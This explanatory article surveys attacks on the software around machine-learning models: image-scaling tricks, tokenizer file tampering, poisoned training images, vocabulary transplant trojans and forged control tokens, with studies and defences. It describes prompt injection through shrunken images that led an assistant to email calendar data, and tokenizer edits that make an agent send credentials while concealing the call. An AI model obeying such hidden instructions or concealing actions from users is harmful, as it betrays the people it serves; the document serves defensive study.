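# Attacks on the software around a machine learning model: preprocessing, tokenizers, data loaders, file formats and libraries

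## What surrounds a model's weights

A trained machine learning model is a file of numbers, called weights, that the model learned in training and that determine what it predicts from a given input. Users of a chatbot or a photo classifier interact with the weights only through ordinary software that prepares the input, loads the model file, runs the arithmetic and turns the result into words or labels. During training, other ordinary software fetched the examples from which the model learned. The word "pipeline" refers to all the software and data that handle a model's inputs, training, files and outputs, apart from the weights.

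An attacker who can alter the pipeline may not need to touch the weights. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) traces this worry to 1984, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source. The paper maps 24 places in a machine learning pipeline where an attacker could insert a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Three are the weights at the start of training, at its end, and after a later optimisation for efficiency. The other 21 are in data, code, settings and hardware.

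### A chat request, step by step

When someone types "Name a red fruit." into a chat application, the application adds it to a list of messages. Each message has some text and a role (user, assistant, or system for the operator's standing instructions). A language model can't take in this list, because it can only continue a sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that this is true of chat models too.

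The first job therefore falls to the chat template, a small program, shipped with the model, that arranges a conversation into the form of the model's training conversations. It does so with control tokens, reserved tokens that mark structure, such as where a user's message ends. Here it puts one control token before the user's text, one after it, and one more to open the assistant's reply. Then comes the tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbered tokens and, later, turns the model's predicted tokens back into text. With invented numbers, the result might be

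1, 412, 17, 905, 2210, 6, 2, 3

where 1, 2 and 3 are the control tokens and the five numbers between 1 and 2 stand for "Name", "a", "red", "fruit" and the full stop.

The model uses these eight numbers and its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on how likely that token is to come next. Sampling code turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. Suppose token 3051 ("Cherry") has a probability of 0.6, token 3388 ("Apple") has 0.3, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Many systems keep only the k most likely tokens, a step called top-k selection, and draw at random from those. Here the draw gives 3051. The software appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, and the next draw gives token 2, which marks the end of a message. Generation stops, the decoder (the tokenizer working in reverse) looks up 3051, and "Cherry" appears on the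 screen.

Models that take images have a preprocessing stage, which changes each input before the model receives it, for example by resizing a photograph to the one size the model accepts.

The whole chat request fits in a line:

output = D(M(E(T(x))))

Here x is the conversation, T is the template, E is the encoder (the half of the tokenizer that turns text into numbers), M is the model together with its sampling code, and D is the decoder. The innermost function is applied first. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) similarly represents a deployed image processor as a composition of stages.

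A change to T, E, D or the sampling code can change M's output even if every weight stays identical. For example, if the decoder's table wrongly mapped 3051, the token number for "Cherry", to "Apple", the user would read "Apple" whenever the model produced that token. Hugging Face's guide documents the effects of changes to T. Without the control token that opens the reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The guide also shows two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that expect different control tokens and would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

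Such changes also happen by accident in large commercial services. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of the requests to one model. Another corrupted token generation. The third, a compiler bug that disturbed top-k selection, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists odd characters and broken code among the symptoms.

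A second episode, in spring 2026, involved software further from the weights, which assembles the model's input. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming tool to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a new standing instruction to keep replies short. That one-line instruction accounted for a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. The interface that outside developers use to access the same models was unaffected.

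None of these faults involved an attacker, but they show that the factors around the weights matter in practice. They also matter for safety guarantees, meaning any claims, proved or based on tests, that a model will or will not behave in a stated way. Every test of a chat model also tests a particular T, E and D.

### A training step

Training uses a different chain of software. The examples are stored on a disk or in a cloud service. Code called the data loader fetches them and decides their order and grouping into batches. Augmentation code may then vary the examples, for instance by rotating a picture or shifting its colours, to give the model more variety than the originals contain. For chat models, Hugging Face advises developers to apply the chat template to the training conversations too, so that the control tokens in training match those used when the model runs.

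The model then makes its predictions, a loss function reduces their errors to a single number, and the optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

A model with one weight shows how code outside the model can corrupt training. The model's prediction is the weight times the input, and the loss is the squared error. With a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9, the model predicts 6, the loss is 9, and the slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. A learning rate of 0.01 then gives a new weight of 2.18, which is closer to the right value of 3. If faulty or malicious code somewhere between storage and loss delivers 3 as the correct answer instead, the slope becomes +18 and the new weight is 1.82, which is further from the right value. The wrong answer causes this error even though the update rule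 works correctly and nobody edits the weight directly.

Real training repeats this step many times over a very large number of weights, and the corrupted value can be something other than a label. Clifford and colleagues list earlier attacks that planted backdoors by reordering the data before training or by tampering with the loss function.

### Files, repositories and dependencies

After training, the developer has to save the weights and usually wants to share them. Serialization means writing a program's objects to a file, and deserialization means reading them back. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. Loading a pickle file can run code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* calls pickle insecure and describes a function that loads safetensors files when they are available. Safetensors is a format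 that stores only arrays of numbers and their description.

People who run models on their own machines mostly use a third format, GGUF, which bundles the weights, tokenizer and chat template in a single file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. The companies that train models typically release the weights at full precision, and community members make the smaller GGUF versions that people run. Someone with no connection to the model's developer has therefore often handled the template inside the file.

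A model repository is an online folder that holds a model's files, sometimes including Python code. A configuration file can describe a model built from standard layers, but a new kind of layer needs code that specifies how its weights are used. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. To use one of these models, a user turns on the trust_remote_code option, and the repository's code then runs on their machine with the same privileges as any other local Python program. Hugging Face recommends downloading a specific revision of the repository, so that the code cannot change after the user has looked at it.

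A model's software also has dependencies, the libraries that a program needs and usually downloads from a public package index. These libraries generally have dependencies of their own. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the example of Google Translate, whose engineers cut its code from 500,000 lines to 500 by moving to neural networks. Those 500 lines depended on TensorFlow, a machine learning library of 2.5 million lines, which in turn depends on NumPy, a numerical library. In 2019, researchers found a flaw in NumPy that let attackers run arbitrary code, and it affected every machine learning library that used NumPy.

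### What attackers can reach

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker, from strangers, who can only send prompts, to insiders with access to deployment settings. Most published work on pipeline attacks involves one of four attacker positions.

Anyone who can send a message, upload a picture or write a web page that a model later reads can supply an input. An attacker with only this access controls x in the formula and nothing else, so they have to exploit how the existing software handles x. Lohn shows a picture of a university campus that becomes a picture of a triceratops when a library shrinks it for a classifier.

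An attacker can publish a file by uploading a model under a new name, often as an improved copy of a popular one, or by taking over a trusted author's account. Fogel and colleagues point out that publishing a template backdoor this way requires no access to the training data or the victim's servers, and no change to the weights.

Some attackers publish a malicious library under a name similar to a popular one's, so that people who mistype the name install it. Lohn reports at least 40 such cases between 2017 and 2020 on PyPI, the main index for Python libraries. Other attackers gain control of a legitimate library. The tired volunteer who maintained Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, handed it to another volunteer, who promptly altered it to steal Bitcoin.

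An employee with write access, or an intruder with that employee's credentials, may be able to change the data loader, loss function, template or sampling code directly. This position gives an attacker the broadest access, since it can include both training and deployment.

The boundaries leak. An outsider whose library runs on a company's training machines has gained much of what an insider has.

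### Three results that are easy to confuse

An attack on the pipeline can take over a computer, change a model's output, or change what a model learns. These attacks need different defences, but headlines about "malicious models" tend not to distinguish between them.

An attacker who takes over the computer can run code on the victim's machine to steal passwords or install more software. The model may keep working normally, or it may never run. Most security problems with pickle files are of this kind.

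A malicious template can change a model's output without running arbitrary code on the host. Fogel and colleagues contrast this with a flaw found in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models locally, that did let a malicious template run such code. A sandbox, which restricts what a template may execute, deals with that flaw but doesn't stop a template that uses only ordinary template features to add extra instructions to the prompt.

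An attack that changes what a model learns happens during training and alters the weights without the attacker editing them directly. It is the hardest of the three to undo. A user can restore the old behaviour by replacing a tampered template, but a developer who removes a tampered data loader still has the weights it helped to produce. Comparing those weights with the developer's published fingerprint does not reveal the attack, because the developer unknowingly published the altered weights. Provenance, a verifiable record of who made a file, from what and how, might help if it covers training.

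One result of an attack can lead to another. For example, code that runs on a training server can rewrite the data loader. But evidence of one result is not evidence of the others. A file that runs hidden code when a program loads it may still contain a sound model.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments show what an alteration can do under conditions the researchers chose. Fogel and colleagues tested template backdoors on eighteen models, so their result is unlikely to be a fluke, but testing more models would not show how many templates in circulation are malicious.

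A May 2026 record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) describes a flaw in Diffusers, a library for running image-generating and similar models. Before version 0.38.0, the library could run a repository author's code even when the user had not turned on the setting that permits it. This was a serious failure of a safeguard, whether or not anyone exploited it.

Surveys of public repositories cover more code than experiments do, but their measurements are crude. When Siddiq and colleagues ran an automated checker called Bandit over the custom code on Hugging Face, 78% of its findings were uses of "assert" statements, a low-severity problem. A count of flagged code is some evidence of carelessness but weak evidence of attacks.

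Recorded incidents are the most direct proof that attacks have happened outside a laboratory, but they are a biased sample, because undetected attacks leave no record and the victim usually writes the account. A bug that deleted earlier reasoning at Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how much may go unnoticed. It passed human and automated code review, as well as several layers of testing, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause even though nobody was trying to hide it.

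Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if preprocessing turns two different images into exactly the same numbers, no model that receives only those numbers can tell the images apart, however capable it is. The proof requires no access to the weights and covers models that nobody has tested. It assumes that every later stage works only from the processed version, so it may not apply to a system that also passes the original image along a second route.

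## Experiments on image preprocessing

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined nine popular image models and found that each had a fixed input size, most often 224 by 224 pixels. Photographs are usually larger, so software shrinks them first. Machine learning libraries often do this automatically. An attacker can alter a photograph of a sheep so that it becomes a photograph of a wolf when shrunk.

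### How shrinking can change a picture

When a program shrinks a row of eight pixels to two, the simplest routine, nearest neighbour, copies two of the pixels and discards the other six. If it copies the third and seventh, and these have a brightness of 20 (nearly black) while the other six have 200 (fairly bright), the shrunken row is entirely dark even though the original looks mostly bright. A routine that averages each group of four would give (200 + 200 + 20 + 200) / 4 = 155 for both new pixels, which is much closer to the original.

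Other routines compute each new pixel as a weighted average over a small window of the original, known as the filter. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attacks to two quantities. The scaling ratio, β, is the original width divided by the new width, and it sets the distance from one window to the next. The filter width, σ, is the number of pixels across a window. When a square image shrinks to a smaller square, the share of its pixels that can affect the result is at most

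(σ / β)²

Shrinking an eight-by-eight image to two by two with nearest-neighbour scaling uses (1/4)² of the pixels, or 4 out of 64. Shrinking a square image from 2,000 to 299 pixels per side with bilinear scaling, which has a filter width of 2, uses at most 9% of the pixels. An attacker can control the shrunken image by changing only the pixels that are used.

In signal processing, this is a case of aliasing. Regular samples capture a pattern only if their rate is at least twice the pattern's highest frequency. With fewer samples, two quite different patterns can produce the same samples. A wide filter reduces the problem by blending in the pixels between the sampling points. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used imaging libraries and found these filter widths, in pixels:

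| Routine | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | none | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

A scaling filter with a fixed window width skips the pixels between windows when the downscaling ratio exceeds that width. Pillow widens most of its filters as the ratio grows, so every pixel contributes to the output. Area scaling, which all three libraries offer, gives every pixel in the window equal weight.

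### Attacks on libraries and cloud services

Xiao and colleagues first tested their attack on classifiers built with three machine learning libraries, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. It worked against each library's default scaling routine. They had not produced working attack images for area or Lanczos scaling, but warned readers not to assume those routines were safe.

They then tested the attack on commercial image recognition services, which don't disclose their scaling routine or input size. There are few plausible combinations, so the researchers inferred the right one from each service's answers to test images. They hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer for all 935. Microsoft Azure's answers varied more, but it tagged over 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. After the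 researchers reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions.

An image-scaling attack also has to go unnoticed by people. Quiring and colleagues took 600 photographs, hid a different picture in each, and showed a sample of the results to 36 volunteers. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the volunteers missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling ratio passed 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic routines, they always noticed them. The attack could still change the classifier's output with these routines, in 87% of cases for bilinear scaling, but only by visibly damaging the photograph.

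### Why a robust classifier does not help

Much research on image classifiers concerns adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Developers can train a model to give the same answer despite such changes, but this doesn't help against a scaling attack, because the model receives a different picture and may classify it correctly. When Xiao and colleagues gave a classifier their image of a sheep with a hidden wolf, its score for "white wolf" was 0.8890, the same as for the ordinary photograph of the wolf.

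Quiring and colleagues conclude that scaling attacks would succeed even against a network that was fully robust to adversarial examples. They argue this from the mechanism and did not test such a network, but the argument is hard to escape: no amount of training can restore a sheep that the software has already discarded. (Cakiroglu and colleagues' proof covers the limiting case, where two different images reach the model as identical data.)

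*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) shows that an image-scaling attacker needs to know the scaling routine and the classifier's input size, but needs no access to the weights or the training data. Lohn paired 1,000 photographs at random and hid one of each pair in the other, so that it would appear when the image was scaled to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of a classifier called Inception. Inception's top prediction was right for 86.6% of the hidden pictures, almost the same as its 86.9% on ordinary photographs. A second classifier, VGG16, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, practically never recognised the hidden picture, but its accuracy on the visible picture fell from 71.3% to 34.3%. Lohn also altered a photograph of a sloth so that it became a shark at Inception's input size and a boat at VGG16's.

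### Hiding changes to training images

A developer who checks a training set by eye will probably look at the full-size images, but the model learns from the shrunken ones. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could use this difference to hide tampering. They enlarged the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, to 256 by 256 pixels so that the training software would have to shrink them again.

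In one experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to some of the training images and relabelling those images as a class of their choice. With 5% of the training images altered, the model assigned almost any test image with the patch to that class, and its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Hiding the patch with a scaling attack did not weaken the backdoor. Some odd noise remained where the patch had been, but the researchers judged that a quick check would miss it.

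The other experiment kept every label correct. The researchers blended a faint copy of one picture, such as a particular dog, into training images of another class, such as cats, so that the model would learn to call that dog a cat. A careful viewer could make out the dog unless the researchers also used scaling, which made it disappear from the full-size images while the attack worked almost as well.

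The experiments used a single small model and enlarged thumbnails, which represent real photographs poorly. They also assume that the attacker knows how the developer will shrink the images, which an insider is most likely to know. But the concealment relies on the same sampling gap as the attacks on finished classifiers, so there is little reason to think it is limited to this dataset. Unlike attacks that only reorder the training data, this attack leaves altered files that someone could find.

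### How well prevention works

Lohn concluded that these attacks are a real problem, but that defenders who know about them can easily detect and defeat them, and that only some default settings are vulnerable.

The experiments on prevention largely support this. Lohn switched on antialiasing, an option that makes the shrinking routine blend many more pixels. Inception's accuracy on the hidden pictures fell to 0.3%, about what guessing would achieve, and its accuracy on the visible ones recovered to 82.1%. Antialiasing also blurs ordinary photographs slightly, which lowered accuracy on them by about two percentage points, and it can make the shrinking of large images orders of magnitude slower.

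Quiring and colleagues also designed attacks specifically against area scaling. These made the classifier report the hidden picture every time, but they typically had to overwrite about half of the photograph's pixels, which made the hidden picture visible. It remained visible even when the researchers chose the most favourable photograph for each hidden picture. Area scaling leaves faint traces of the attack that can still confuse a classifier, so the researchers also built a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling routine is about to use with the median of its neighbours. The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of the altered images. It took far less time than running the classifier.

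Lohn's point about defaults is weaker. TensorFlow and OpenCV, two of the most popular libraries, were vulnerable by default, and PyTorch was safer because it relied on Pillow. But Quiring and colleagues note that Pillow defaulted to nearest neighbour when a program used it directly, and this was the only Pillow routine in their tests that left the attack invisible. A developer who used Pillow directly could therefore still be exposed.

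### How well detection works

Prevention protects the model, but a developer needs a detector to learn whether anyone has tampered with a dataset. Lohn observed that the altered pixels form a regular grid. A person can find the grid by zooming in, and it stands out when software converts the image into its component frequencies.

Small changes are harder to detect. Quiring and Rieck tested two detectors proposed by Xiao and colleagues, which compare an image before and after shrinking. The better one caught 94.5% of the faint whole-image blends and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images. Neither could reliably find the small patches, and a modified attack made the blends much harder to catch too.

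Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, developed better methods for detecting these attacks. A defender who knows the original and final sizes of an image can calculate where the attack's frequencies should appear. Detectors that check those positions were between 99.9% and 100% accurate when the attacker had replaced the whole image. When the attacker had changed only a small area, the best of them was about 90% accurate, while older detectors did no better than chance. The frequency methods failed against attackers who knew about the detector. Methods that examine the pixels directly worked better against such attackers, so Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommend using both.

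### Hidden instructions in commercial assistants

By 2025 many AI assistants could read text in images and act on it, which made hidden text more useful to attackers than a hidden picture. In August of that year, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described images with hidden written instructions that became legible only after shrinking. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions in material it was only supposed to read.

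The security firm's main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. The user uploaded an apparently harmless picture. The assistant's software shrank it, which revealed hidden instructions. The model followed them, and Zapier emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The theft also depended on the Zapier connection's default setup, which approved every action automatically.

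Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer platform Vertex AI, and Genspark, another company's AI assistant. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image to the user while the model received the shrunken one. The firm published no success rates, so its tests show that these products were vulnerable but not how reliably an attack would work. Neither its account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* mentions a reply from the vendors.

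Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product must shrink an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive, even in command-line tools. Above all, text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The firm advises against relying on a less vulnerable scaling routine, while Quiring and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about area scaling.

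Trail of Bits did not investigate how each vendor had chosen its scaling routine, so any explanation of why the fault reappeared five years later, despite published remedies, is partly a guess. One likely reason is that the problem seemed to belong to older software. Newer models are less likely to require a fixed input size, but the products around them may still shrink large uploads. The remedies also depended on individual developers, who had to know about the attack and accept slower or blurrier scaling. Lohn claimed that defence is trivial if defenders are aware of the threat, but they seem not to have been.

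### Tests since then

Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report in *Chameleon* that an attack which adjusts the image in response to the model's answers succeeded in 87% to 91% of trials on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence is weak because they used 20 images and one model, and their abstract gives a different figure, 84.5%.

In November 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues published a larger study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 pictures of busy textures, such as foliage or woven fabric, with written instructions worked into the pattern. They counted a success when a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after they shrank the picture. Across four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.6%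 at 336 by 336. They chose the smallest size as a stress test and did not establish that any of the services shrinks images that far.

The models also read the hidden instructions far more often than they obeyed them. When the researchers placed the pictures on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in about 68% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30% and 3.7%.

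These pictures differ from the earlier attacks because their letters are part of the coarse pattern of light and dark. Averaging preserves that pattern, so a routine that gives every pixel equal weight does not remove the letters. In a separate test on an open model, area scaling reduced the success rate only from 68% to 67%. This supports Trail of Bits' warning about relying on the choice of routine, although area scaling remains a good defence against the attacks Quiring and colleagues proposed it for.

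A consistency check did help. It compares the full-size picture with nine shrunken versions and rejects the picture if text appears only in the small ones. The check cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and that of an attack adapted to evade it from 42.5% to 15%. It rejected none of 110 harmless pictures, but it has to process every upload ten times.

Attackers can also hide instructions in images without relying on scaling. Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, blended text into the backgrounds of ordinary photographs and manipulated GPT-4 Turbo's output in up to 64% of tests. Even an assistant that never resizes images would therefore need to ask for the user's approval before taking actions such as emailing their calendar to someone they don't know.

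## Experiments on tokenizers

Image-scaling attacks exploit the difference between the picture a person sees and the one a model receives. The difference is larger for text, because the model receives only token numbers. The tokenizer's settings are usually in a plain text file, which is much easier to edit than the weights.

### Encoding and decoding as table lookups

The core of a tokenizer is its vocabulary, a table that pairs strings of characters with numbers. The encoder uses the table to convert strings to numbers, and the decoder does the reverse.

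Suppose a tokenizer's table maps token 1 to "yes" and token 2 to "no". Someone asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the model predicts token 2 with a probability of 0.9. The user reads "no". If an attacker swaps the two strings in the table, the model makes the same prediction, but the user reads "yes".

The swap also affects the input, so a user who types "yes" now sends the model a 2. If the model repeats the 2, the decoder turns it back into "yes" and the errors cancel out. A developer who checks the tokenizer by encoding and then decoding a text would therefore see nothing wrong.

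Real tokenizers process the text before the lookup. A normaliser first standardises it, for example by converting different kinds of space to the same character. Merge rules then join small pieces into larger ones, such as "N", "e" and "w" into "New". Tampering with either step can also change which numbers the model receives.

### Tampering with the tokenizer file

NVIDIA's 2024 warning *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* notes that a tokenizer should match each string to one number and each number to one string. Common implementations, including Hugging Face's AutoTokenizer, do not enforce this, so someone with write access to a model's repository, or to the copy on a user's computer, could give two words the same number. In NVIDIA's example, an instruction to deny access to unauthorised users reaches the model as an instruction to allow it. A similar edit can reverse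 a correct answer from the model.

Enforcing one-to-one matching between strings and numbers would not prevent the swap of "yes" and "no", because each string still has its own number. A defender would have to compare the file with a genuine copy or test the whole system's answers. Investigators may also struggle to explain the odd behaviour afterwards if the logs contain only text, so NVIDIA recommends logging at the token level.

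*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), published by the security firm HiddenLayer, demonstrates attacks of this kind on AI agents. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured outputs that the surrounding software carries out, such as fetching a web page or running a command. Each demonstration changed a single string in the vocabulary. One edit sent the agent's web requests through an attacker's server, another replaced a harmless command with a destructive one, and another added an extra tool call to every legitimate one. In HiddenLayer's video, an extra call sends the user's credentials to the attacker's server. The server's reply contains an instruction not to mention the call, and the user sees only the task they requested.

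The method applies to models in the safetensors, GGUF and ONNX formats. Safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but that doesn't prevent this attack because the tokenizer is stored in a separate file.

These are demonstrations, and Divyanshu gives no success rates. Decoding produces the altered string every time the model predicts that token. Nobody has measured how often an agent in real use would produce the token where it does damage, or how often other safeguards would stop the result. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) would not repair the tokenizer file, because it does not regenerate the vocabulary. One tokenizer may serve hundreds of derivative models, according to NVIDIA, so a bad one could spread widely.

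In *When Tokenizers Drift*, Verma and Zhang of the security firm Trend Micro altered the merge rules for five small models and left the weights unchanged. The same sentences then needed about twice as many tokens. For GPT-2, the average rose from 0.321 to 0.681 tokens per character of English. A context window (the most the model could take in at once) of 4,000 tokens therefore held about 5,900 characters instead of 12,500. At $8 per million tokens, a thousand requests of 1,500 characters each would cost $8.17 instead of $3.85.

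All five models started from exactly the same average, which suggests that they share much the same tokenizer, so the experiment is closer to one test than to five. The researchers say the models still answered normally but report no measure of answer quality.

Another demonstration used an altered normaliser. An ordinary exchange with a customer-support chatbot led the surrounding software to download a harmless test file, because the software ran any output that looked like a command.

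Verma and Zhang advise developers to record a fingerprint of every tokenizer file, check it whenever a model loads, and investigate any change of more than 10% to 15% in tokens per character. Counting tokens would reveal only the inflated bills, whereas a fingerprint taken from a genuine file would also reveal the swap of "yes" and "no". OSV's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026) records a separate problem, a flaw in Hugging Face's tokenizers library that could crash a program when it loaded a malformed tokenizer file.

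### Moving a tokenizer from one model to another

Developers often combine open models instead of training new ones. If the models' vocabularies differ, developers may need to copy tokens from one model, the donor, into another, the base. Each copied token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the base model.

Common transplant tools calculate the new embedding from tokens that both models share. They express the token's embedding in the donor as a weighted sum of the shared tokens' embeddings, and then use the same weighting in the base:

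donor: new embedding = c₁ × A + c₂ × B

base: new embedding = c₁ × A′ + c₂ × B′

A and B are the embeddings of two shared tokens in the donor, and A′ and B′ are the embeddings of the same tokens in the base. In a simplified example where each embedding is a single number, let A = 3, B = −3, A′ = 3 and B′ = 2. Adding half of each token's embedding then gives 0 in the donor but 2.5 in the base. A token can therefore have almost no influence in the donor and a strong influence in the base.

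Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*. They added one token and its embedding to the donor, without changing the base or the transplant tool. After the transplant, they counted how many answers contained the added token, using 256 prompts from each of three sets: general instructions, reading comprehension and school mathematics.

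The experiments covered all 20 pairings of five small models, with each model as donor to every other. In 10 pairings, the token appeared in at least half of the base's answers to one or more of the prompt sets, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers to any set. The attack failed almost completely in four pairings, with rates below 2%. Two of these were between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, one in each direction. In the other two, Gemma-3-1B was the donor, with Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2-2B as the base. But when Gemma-2-2B was the donor and Gemma-3-1B the base, the token appeared in nearly every answer.

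In two of the pairings, the researchers also tested the effect of adding tokens with random embeddings. These tokens never appeared in the base model's answers, so an ordinary transplant is unlikely to cause the problem.

Checks on the donor found nothing wrong. Its benchmark scores barely changed, the new embedding fell well within the normal range, and a standard scanner for suspicious tokens missed it in all 20 pairings. Liu, Yu and colleagues explain in *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, their informal account of the work, that the harmful behaviour appears only after the transplant, so auditing the donor alone cannot detect it.

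Testing the combined model seems more promising, since a string that appears in most answers is easy to notice. Some of the pairings are also unrealistic, because even a clean transplant damaged the base so badly that few people would want to use it. But in six of a larger set of 65 pairings, Liu and colleagues found that the base still worked well after a clean transplant, and that the attack put the token in at least 90% of answers to one of the prompt sets.

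Later changes to the combined model did not reliably remove the token. After the researchers fine-tuned one affected model on school mathematics, the token disappeared from its mathematics answers but remained in 64% of its answers to general instructions. Merging the weights with those of a clean model left the token in close to 100% of answers. The researchers suggest checking new embeddings during the transplant or retraining them afterwards, but have not fully evaluated either remedy.

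### Control tokens in ordinary text

The attacks described so far require an altered file, but control tokens can cause trouble even when every file is genuine. Each control token has a written name, which anyone who downloads an open model can look up. In the "Name a red fruit" example, token 2 marked the end of the user's message. If a user pastes in a document that contains the written name of token 2, the encoder may turn the name into a real 2. The model then receives a false boundary, and the text after it can pass for a new message from the user, the operator or a tool.

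Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, measured how common this weakness is. From the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, they selected the 256 that had a chat template and control tokens and whose tokenizers loaded without running the repository's code. In all 256, text in a user's message could produce a reserved token.

The usual protection is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat the written names of special tokens as ordinary text. With this setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still produced reserved tokens from a message. The setting covers only tokens that the publisher has labelled as special, and many publishers leave some of their control tokens unlabelled. Most of the failures involved the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents rely on. The setting worked for all 16 tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but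 failed for 84.7% of the 59 in the Qwen family.

A separate count in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The setting missed tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. Those 33 configurations accounted for 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face.

Both studies counted tokenizers that allow forgery, not successful attacks. An attack can still fail if the service filters its messages first or the model ignores the forged message.

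### A tokenizer that cannot write control tokens

Yang and colleagues propose a fix that they call nameless tokenization. The software that applies the template inserts control tokens directly as numbers. All message text goes through an encoder whose table contains no names for control tokens. If a user types the name of token 2, the encoder has to spell it out with several ordinary tokens. In symbols:

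E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

Here E(t) is the set of tokens the encoder produces from the text t, C is the set of control tokens, and ∅ means that the two sets have no tokens in common. The guarantee follows from the contents of the table, so it covers untested texts. The researchers also tested 16,415 variations on the names of control tokens. With no protection, 27.3% produced a reserved token. The usual setting reduced this to 5.1%, and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero.

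Filters that delete control-token names also blocked every variation, but they damage legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a chat template. On 200 tasks that involved copying, counting or editing these names, models' accuracy was 8.5% with standard tokenization, 2.2% with a deleting filter and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. Nameless tokenization made almost no difference on ordinary tasks.

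The guarantee doesn't cover services that accept token numbers directly from users, and it doesn't stop malicious instructions in plain language. It also depends on an unaltered vocabulary, so it would not protect against the edits that HiddenLayer demonstrated.

### Why forged messages still work

Yang and colleagues then tested how much the fix helps against actual attacks. Five open models performed simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, on texts with an added instruction to print a particular code. The instruction's wording stayed the same while the markers around it varied. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model printed the code.

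| Markers around the instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user message | 99.9 | 92.8 |
| Forged system message | 46.9 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 7.4 |

Without the reserved tokens, a forged user message still succeeded 92.8% of the time, about as often as one with misspelled markers. The reserved tokens added only 7.1 percentage points, so most of the forged message's advantage over a bare instruction came from text that looked like a boundary.

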